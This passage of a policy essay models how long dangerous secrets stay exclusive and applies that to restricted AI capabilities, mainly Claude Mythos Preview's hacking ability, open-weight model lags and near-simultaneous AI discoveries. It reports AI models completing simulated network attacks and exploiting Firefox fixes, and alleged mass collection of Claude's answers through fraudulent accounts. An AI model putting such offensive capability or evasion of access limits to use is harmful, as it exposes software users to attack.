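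Biologists have had to make these decisions about results that could help someone create a dangerous pathogen. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, conclude from cases involving mousepox, bird flu and botulinum toxin that existing security measures are poorly suited to hazardous information. They recommend considering the hazard before doing the work, which would avoid what happened with bird flu, where two laboratories already had results when the argument began. They also suggest weighing how much a result would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. A laboratory could, for example, tell vaccine developers and withhold the details from everyone else.

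### Outlasting a defence

Sometimes a delay is valuable in itself. An army that hides the date of an attack needs the secret to last only until the attack begins. Hagen makes a similar point about conspiracies, many of which need only temporary secrecy to succeed. For a dangerous discovery, though, delay is most useful if someone spends it preparing. If a defence takes *D* years, the chance that nobody else finds the secret first is

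e^(−λ*D*).

When leaks also matter, λ + ℓ replaces λ. The table shows how the chance depends on this combined rate and on how long the defence takes.

| Combined rate per year | Mean life | 3-month defence | 1-year defence | 3-year defence | 10-year defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 98% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 95% | 82% | 55% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 93% | 74% | 41% | 5% |
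| 1 | 1 year | 78% | 37% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 5 months | 54% | 8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A secret with a mean life of only a year is still well worth keeping if the defence takes three months. That is the usual reason for hiding a software flaw while its maker prepares a fix. Recent reports of AI-found flaws in Linux suggest rediscovery rates between 1.4 and 3.5 a year, if duplicates arrive within a month. At those rates, a three-month fix has a roughly even chance of being ready before someone else finds the flaw. If the defence takes ten years, a secret with a mean life of ten years will probably come out too soon.

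Few people know in advance how long a defence will take. Suppose its completion is also random, with a constant rate δ. The defenders then finish before the discoverers with probability δ/(δ + λ). If the defence takes three years on average and λ is 0.1, they finish first 77 per cent of the time, close to the 74 per cent for a fixed three years. If λ is 1, they finish first 25 per cent of the time instead of 5, because the defence is occasionally ready early. Uncertainty about *D* therefore makes even a short-lived secret somewhat more useful than the table suggests.

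The delay from secrecy helps only if someone is working on a defence. The task force thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses in military systems until there were remedies. It also warned that the restrictions must not stop people from recognising a weakness or fixing it.

### What secrecy costs the defenders

Secrecy can lengthen *D* by keeping information from the people who might build the defence. The task force suspected that classification sometimes kept information from America's friends more effectively than from its potential enemies. It stopped restrained allies and incompetents, but a determined and unscrupulous opponent could usually get the information anyway.

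The task force believed that the American lead in microwave electronics and computers grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release wartime research. It also believed that work on peaceful nuclear reactors sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s, and it doubted that transistors would have developed so successfully in secret. These are experienced people's opinions about what would have happened under continued secrecy. These fields were also attracting money and talent for other reasons, so the examples do not show how much difference openness made.

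The task force was also concerned that laboratories doing highly classified research were finding it harder to recruit the ablest scientists, and that those who did join became isolated from their peers. This had mattered less in the Second World War, because most of the best scientists and engineers were already inside the secret projects. By 1970 most were outside, and restrictions on access kept them from working on problems they might have solved. Restricting access reduces *N* in Grimes's model, and with it the leak rate, but it also reduces the number of people who can work on the defence.

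Secrecy can lead to bad decisions as well as slow ones. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* gives the example of the British navy, which in 1912–13 chose a system for aiming its ships' guns. The navy kept the candidate systems and the selection process secret, and this was a major reason it picked the inferior one. The mistake hurt the navy severely at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

A rough calculation shows how large the loss of speed can be before secrecy stops being worthwhile. Suppose that a defence takes one year if everyone can work on it and three years if only a few people can. Publication gives attackers the information immediately, so the public is exposed for one year. With secrecy, there is no exposure until someone else finds the secret or it leaks. If the combined rate is *r*, the average exposure before the defence is ready is

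*D* − (1 − e^(−*rD*))/*r*,

where *D* is now three years. At a combined rate of 0.1 a year, this comes to about five months, so secrecy is clearly better. At 0.3, it is just over a year, and the two policies are about equal. At a rate of 1, it is two years, and secrecy has doubled the exposure it was meant to prevent. If secrecy slowed the work only from one year to 18 months, it would be the better policy up to a rate of about 1.9 a year.

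The calculation assumes that attackers can use the information as soon as they have it. If they need a year to turn it into a weapon, a public effort that produces a defence in one year leaves no exposure, and openness looks much better. Openness looks worse if the defence depends on millions of people installing or buying something, since publishing the finding will not make them act much faster.

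Sharing a secret with selected defenders is a middle course between the two policies, and its value also depends on the rates of rediscovery (λ) and leaks (ℓ). The chance that the secret outlasts the work on a defence is e^(−(λ + ℓ)*D*), so bringing in more people helps if it shortens the work by a larger factor than it raises the combined rate. Suppose λ is 0.1, ℓ is 0.05, and more help would halve the time needed. The combined rate could then double from 0.15 to 0.3 before sharing reduced that chance. Since rediscovery does not depend on how many insiders know, the leak rate could quadruple, from 0.05 to 0.2. The owner therefore has less to lose by sharing a secret that outsiders are likely to find soon anyway.

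## How long do restricted AI capabilities stay exclusive?

An AI developer can withhold the method behind a capability, the trained model that has it, or the news that it exists. A rival who learns the method still needs data and computing power to train a model. Someone who gets the model can use the capability without knowing the method. Someone who hears only the news learns that the capability is achievable, which may be enough to make them try to develop it.

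A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and the developers can't take them back.

The replication lag is the time from the first demonstration of an AI capability to its appearance in another developer's model. It differs from the time to independent rediscovery because the second developer may have copied the first, and because every capability in the table was publicly known from the start. If a company keeps a capability secret, outsiders cannot tell when it began, so they cannot calculate a lag.

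| Capability | First shown | Matched by | Lag | What the developer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writing (GPT-2) | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | The largest model |
| Step-by-step reasoning (o1) | September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months | The method and the weights |
| Hacking (Claude Mythos Preview) | April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Under a month | The method, the weights and public access |
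| The same | April 2026 | Open-weight models, probably autumn 2026 | Perhaps 6 to 8 months | The same |

### GPT-2 and o1

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published the method and a small version but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University did so by adapting the published code of a similar model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They released the result as OpenGPT-2. OpenAI released its own largest version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

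Gokaslan and Cohen did not have to rediscover the method, because it was public. The six months are only how long it took for someone to want the model enough to train it and publish the weights.

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, letting people use the model but not publishing its method. o1 works through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from users, but disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. It also showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored close to o1 on mathematics and programming tests, along with the model's weights and a description of its method.

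DeepSeek lagged the o1 preview by four months but the full version, released in December, by only about six weeks. Rivals had also learned roughly which approach to try from OpenAI's announcement, so DeepSeek had a much easier task than someone who had to think of it unprompted.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had anything similar. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

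OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI published its results on 30 April, the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of the hardest tasks in AISI's separate hacking tests, and Mythos solved 68.6 per cent.

A newer version of Mythos soon moved ahead again. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that it completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Ten attempts are too few to rank two similar models on the network attack. If both had the same chance of success, about one in two, Mythos would still lead by at least three about 13 per cent of the time. The industrial attack is better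 evidence of a lead, since no earlier model had completed it.

Anthropic also loosened its restriction quickly. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most people therefore waited about two months for the general abilities of this class of model, while its full hacking ability stayed restricted for longer.

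By the end of the year, the capability withheld in April was no longer the most advanced. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's new model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in one set of hacking tests, up from 17 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, the UK institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and got extra starting access through a setup error. A company that wants to keep dangerous capabilities exclusive therefore has to decide again every few months what to restrict, and each decision starts a new lag before others catch up.

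### How far behind are open-weight models?

A rival that matches a capability can restrict its model too, so open-weight models are a better measure of when a capability becomes available to everyone. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* described tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was a few months behind the leading American models on hacking and biology tasks, and refused none of the dangerous requests.

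In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, a finding listed in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

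The lag is shorter for general AI ability. Epoch AI first estimated an average lag of three months on an index that combines many tests, and later found an average of four months since January 2026. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and Amazon's Ergo about six.

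| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American model | 6 months |

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so a model can match a rival's score without matching its ability. An outsider who needed the capability for real work might therefore have to wait nearly twice as long as scores on public tests suggest.

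These measurements also describe only past lags. Researchers take the best open model and find the older closed model it equals. If a closed model then makes a large jump, the measured lag doesn't show how long others will take to match it. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would reach the level of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Those two models had already exceeded AISI's earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

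With a lag of six to seven months, the best open models of October 2026 were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of March or April. Open models probably reached the level of the first Mythos Preview in the autumn, or a little later if Mythos was well above the trend when it appeared. Testing both on the same simulated networks would give much better evidence.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same length. AISI measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert, and estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a lag of six and a half months means the best closed models can do tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best open ones can. At the institute's previous estimate of eight months per doubling, the same lag would mean tasks 1.8 times as long.

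### Rediscovery or copying?

Rivals can catch up by finding a method themselves, copying a model's answers, hiring people who know how it works, following published hints, or getting enough computing power to use what they already know. Only finding the method independently counts as rediscovery.

Copying is a poor explanation for how quickly GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. Large models take months to develop, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before April, and few people outside Anthropic could have collected Mythos's answers. The Decoder reports that AISI sees hacking ability increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the institute thinks the gains were not limited to one family of models.

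For such a capability, the number of searchers, *n*, includes every company trying to build a better programming model, even those with no interest in hacking. Anthropic could restrict Mythos, but that gave OpenAI no reason to stop improving its own models. This is probably the closest parallel among AI capabilities to two scientists working independently on the same problem, although the companies read the same research and hire from the same pool of people.

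It is harder to know how independently the open-weight developers work. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, though some web pages in its training data contained answers written by those models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

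Even if every accusation is true, copying may not account for most of the catching up. Answers from a stronger model can shorten training, but the copier still needs a good model to start with. As a rough guide, suppose an open developer takes six and a half months to catch up. Without copying, it would take 13 months if copying had contributed half of its progress, and a little over seven if copying had contributed a tenth. Nobody outside these companies knows which share is closer to the truth.

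Restricting a model to selected organisations makes its answers harder to collect. When Anthropic released Fable 5, rivals could again try to collect answers from a model of that class, except those its safeguards blocked. A developer can withhold the most dangerous answers this way while still providing help with general programming, from which rivals may develop much of the same ability.

Staff moves are even harder to measure. In Mansfield's study of American firms, rivals usually learned how a new product worked within about a year. Recent AI capabilities have spread faster, so leaks would explain only part of that spread unless AI researchers carry secrets between companies much more quickly.

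*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms, which reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. More developers can afford to reach that level (the access effect), and the richest developers can use the same improvements to train more capable models (the performance effect). A capability can therefore spread quickly while the developer that had it first keeps a lead in newer ones.

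A simple calculation shows how long computing power alone might hold a rival back. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, and the leader spends *R* times as much on training as the rival, the lag in years is

ln *R* / ln *g*.

If costs fall threefold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing budget will be about two years behind, and one with half the budget will be seven or eight months behind. The lag of six and a half months in hacking would correspond to a rival with 55 per cent of the leader's budget. If open developers have much less than that, they must be making up the difference, perhaps by copying, finding more efficient methods or concentrating on the abilities that the tests measure.

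### Is a few months worth having?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period before a new capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this period to strengthen defences, because preventing the capability's spread would become harder and more intrusive as costs fell. Once a capability is cheap enough, a government would have to watch a great many people and computers to keep it from anyone determined to have it.

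Pilz, Heim and Brown also argue that if the developers with the most computing power reach dangerous capabilities first, they can use their lead to discover the dangers before others have the same models, warn governments and help build defences. This depends on developers looking for the dangers and reporting them. A company that doesn't test for a capability can waste its entire lead.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the opposite view in June. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren read this as an admission that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users, and agreed because open models had caught up.

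Lags measured since then suggest the gap had narrowed but not closed. Six months is too short for a policy that depends on keeping a capability exclusive indefinitely, but long enough for a company to find and fix many flaws in its software. Uren and Toner both expect the capability to spread, but they disagree about whether the delay is worth much.

Another objection is that Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* granted that the model had made real gains on some tests but argued that existing models could repeat one of Anthropic's main examples. If so, the replication lag for that example was zero and the restriction protected nothing. But a model can find a flaw more easily when told where to look. A fair test would give the older model the whole program without mentioning the flaw.

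The buffer is more useful if its length is predictable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 23 open models that each set a new record for open models, and found lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months. If the chance of catching up were constant over time, with an average wait of five months, seven or eight of the 23 lags should have been under two months. The lack of very short lags makes sense if a rival needs at least a couple of months to train a model. Defenders can therefore count on the first weeks more than a constant chance would imply, at least against people who rely on open models. Another leading company may be about to release a similar model, so defenders can't count on those weeks against it.

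Defenders also have to use the time well. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers publish code changes before they send out the update, so attackers can find the flaw by reading the fix. A restricted model that helps developers write thousands of fixes may therefore expose users who are slow to install them, unless the updates reach users before attackers can read the changes.

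Six months may be enough to patch browsers, which update themselves, but it is very short for hospital equipment or industrial machinery that runs for decades on old software. Restricting Mythos made the most sense for software whose makers could find and fix flaws and distribute the updates in that time. For everything else, the restriction only postponed the danger, and its value depends on what people did with the extra months.

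### Two refutations in one day

A replication lag is the time others take to obtain an AI model's abilities. The models can also shorten the time other secrets last by rediscovering them. The most striking case so far comes from theoretical computer science.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether *n* on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps, so each additional switch doubles the work. The hypothesis was that the work grows exponentially for every method, with at least 2ᶜⁿ steps needed in the worst case for some constant *c* greater than zero. More than 800 papers relied on this or a stronger assumption, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies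 of the Same AI* (2026).

The hypothesis is false. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October 2026 with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) in the process, as Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's model found one the same day. Both companies announced their results on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented its refutation with two other discoveries, in mathematics and physics. Both companies' papers give the same running time, 2 to the power of

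*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)),

where *O* means "at most a constant multiple of". As *n* grows, this exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any constant *c*.

By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs that gave up some of the speed for clarity, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These proofs are not rediscoveries, because the people who wrote them knew the hypothesis was false and could read the companies' refutation. They do show that experts needed only two days to make a difficult result easier to use. If a company had announced the refutation but withheld the method, the announcement might still have started a very effective search.

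The companies' results come closest to a real simultaneous discovery. Anthropic's paper describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. If Novaknown's date is right, neither company held the refutation exclusively for more than a day, although each kept it from the public for another ten days.

A constant rate of discovery cannot explain two refutations so close together. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years. By Lipton's method, which estimates the rate from how long a problem has been open, the chance of a second refutation within ten days of the first is about 0.1 per cent. But for nearly all of those years nobody had a model that could do the work. If each company's new model took a month on average to refute the hypothesis once it started on the problem, the chance of the second succeeding within ten days of the first would be about 28 per cent. The coincidence would then mostly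 reflect two companies developing similar models at about the same time and aiming them at the same famous problems.

The identical running times suggest that the methods were related, but two different arguments can also reach the same limit. Both models had presumably learned from much of the same published research. As with earlier multiples, this doesn't make either result a copy, but it makes the second less surprising than if it had come from a model trained on completely different research.

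### When is a near-tie independent?

Announcement dates can be misleading because companies watch each other. OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, where the flow becomes infinitely fast. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced that they had solved several closely related problems. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba.

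The two teams had been in contact before either announcement. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said it had offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. Buckmaster said that the company had played hardball, and that the approach an OpenAI researcher described on a call sounded suspiciously like their own. He and Alpöge had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. The 12-hour gap therefore reflects how the teams managed their publicity, and is little evidence of when each had the result or how long either could have kept it secret.

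One pair of discoveries, even if certainly independent, isn't enough to estimate how often two companies solve the same problem. The estimate also has to count the problems that only one company solved and those that both tried and failed to solve. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

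Two companies can make the same discovery within days of each other by coincidence. Suppose each tries the same 500 famous problems over 100 days and solves 50, chosen at random and at random times. On average, they will both solve five of the same problems, and they will finish about one of these within ten days of each other. Journalists would write about that one, and a reader who saw only that story might conclude that every AI discovery is repeated within days, although 90 per cent of the problems each company solved would not have been solved by the other.

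### Do similar models find the same things?

Real models are more alike than those in the invented example, where success on a problem was random. In July 2026, two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography 3 hours and 18 minutes apart, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The result concerned unclonable encryption, which aims to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read once the key is known.

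Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, had heard the question posed at a research institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara used a system that has models propose solutions and criticise them. Both approaches found a proof within about two weeks of the talk. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that Ananth's student Yao-Ting Lin heard about Sahai and Ananth's proof and received a draft from Ragavan on the same afternoon, and put the teams in touch.

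Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier. Since then, a new model had raised the chance of success, *q*, just as the question's new popularity raised the number of searchers, *n*. Ananth said that when someone now mentions an open problem, the first step is to check whether GPT can solve it. The teams were not fully independent because they had heard about the problem in the same place, as had the telephone engineers who filed similar patents after attending the same meetings.

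Their model had also drawn on earlier human work. The construction it first proposed to Ananth and Sahai was essentially one that Anne Broadbent and several colleagues had published earlier that year. The new contribution was a proof that the scheme had the stronger form of security that researchers wanted. Broadbent said that, in hindsight, this was an obvious thing to look into. A finding that follows so closely from the literature was probably never likely to stay secret for long, but before such models existed it might have gone unproved for years simply because few people had time to work on it.

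Because AI models resemble one another, more people using them does not necessarily mean more independent attempts to discover a secret. If twenty teams each have a 5 per cent chance of success and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. If all twenty ask the same model in much the same way, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and that chance could be little more than 5 per cent.

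When a discovery is being kept secret, somebody has already made it. Suppose two models each solve 10 per cent of a large set of problems. If their successes are unrelated, the second model has a 10 per cent chance of solving any problem the first has solved. If they solve exactly the same problems, the second is certain to solve it. Similarity between models can therefore make a discovery less likely to happen at all, but much more likely to be repeated once one model has made it. The duplicate reports of software flaws found with the same AI tools fit this pattern.

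The second searcher still has to ask the right question. Both teams in the encryption case knew that unclonable encryption was an open problem, and every theorist knew about the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A discovery that answers a question nobody else has asked may stay secret as long as it would have before, or longer if everyone else is using the same models on famous problems. Keeping the question secret may then protect the discovery better than keeping the answer secret.

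If the question is well known, the replication lag roughly indicates how long an AI-made discovery can stay exclusive. A company that finds something with an unreleased model keeps its advantage until a rival has a comparable model and tries the same problem. This may take another leading company days or weeks, and people who depend on open models several months. The company's lead is longer than the published lag if it had the model well before anyone else knew, because published lags are measured from the first demonstration.

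All three of these near-ties come from mathematics or theoretical computer science, where a model can easily try many ideas and a proof can be checked without a laboratory. AI will probably shorten the wait less for secrets that depend on experiments. If half of a project's time goes to reasoning and half to growing crystals, and a model does the reasoning ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 per cent of the original time. A rival also needs the crystals, the equipment and permission to use them, which a better model doesn't provide.
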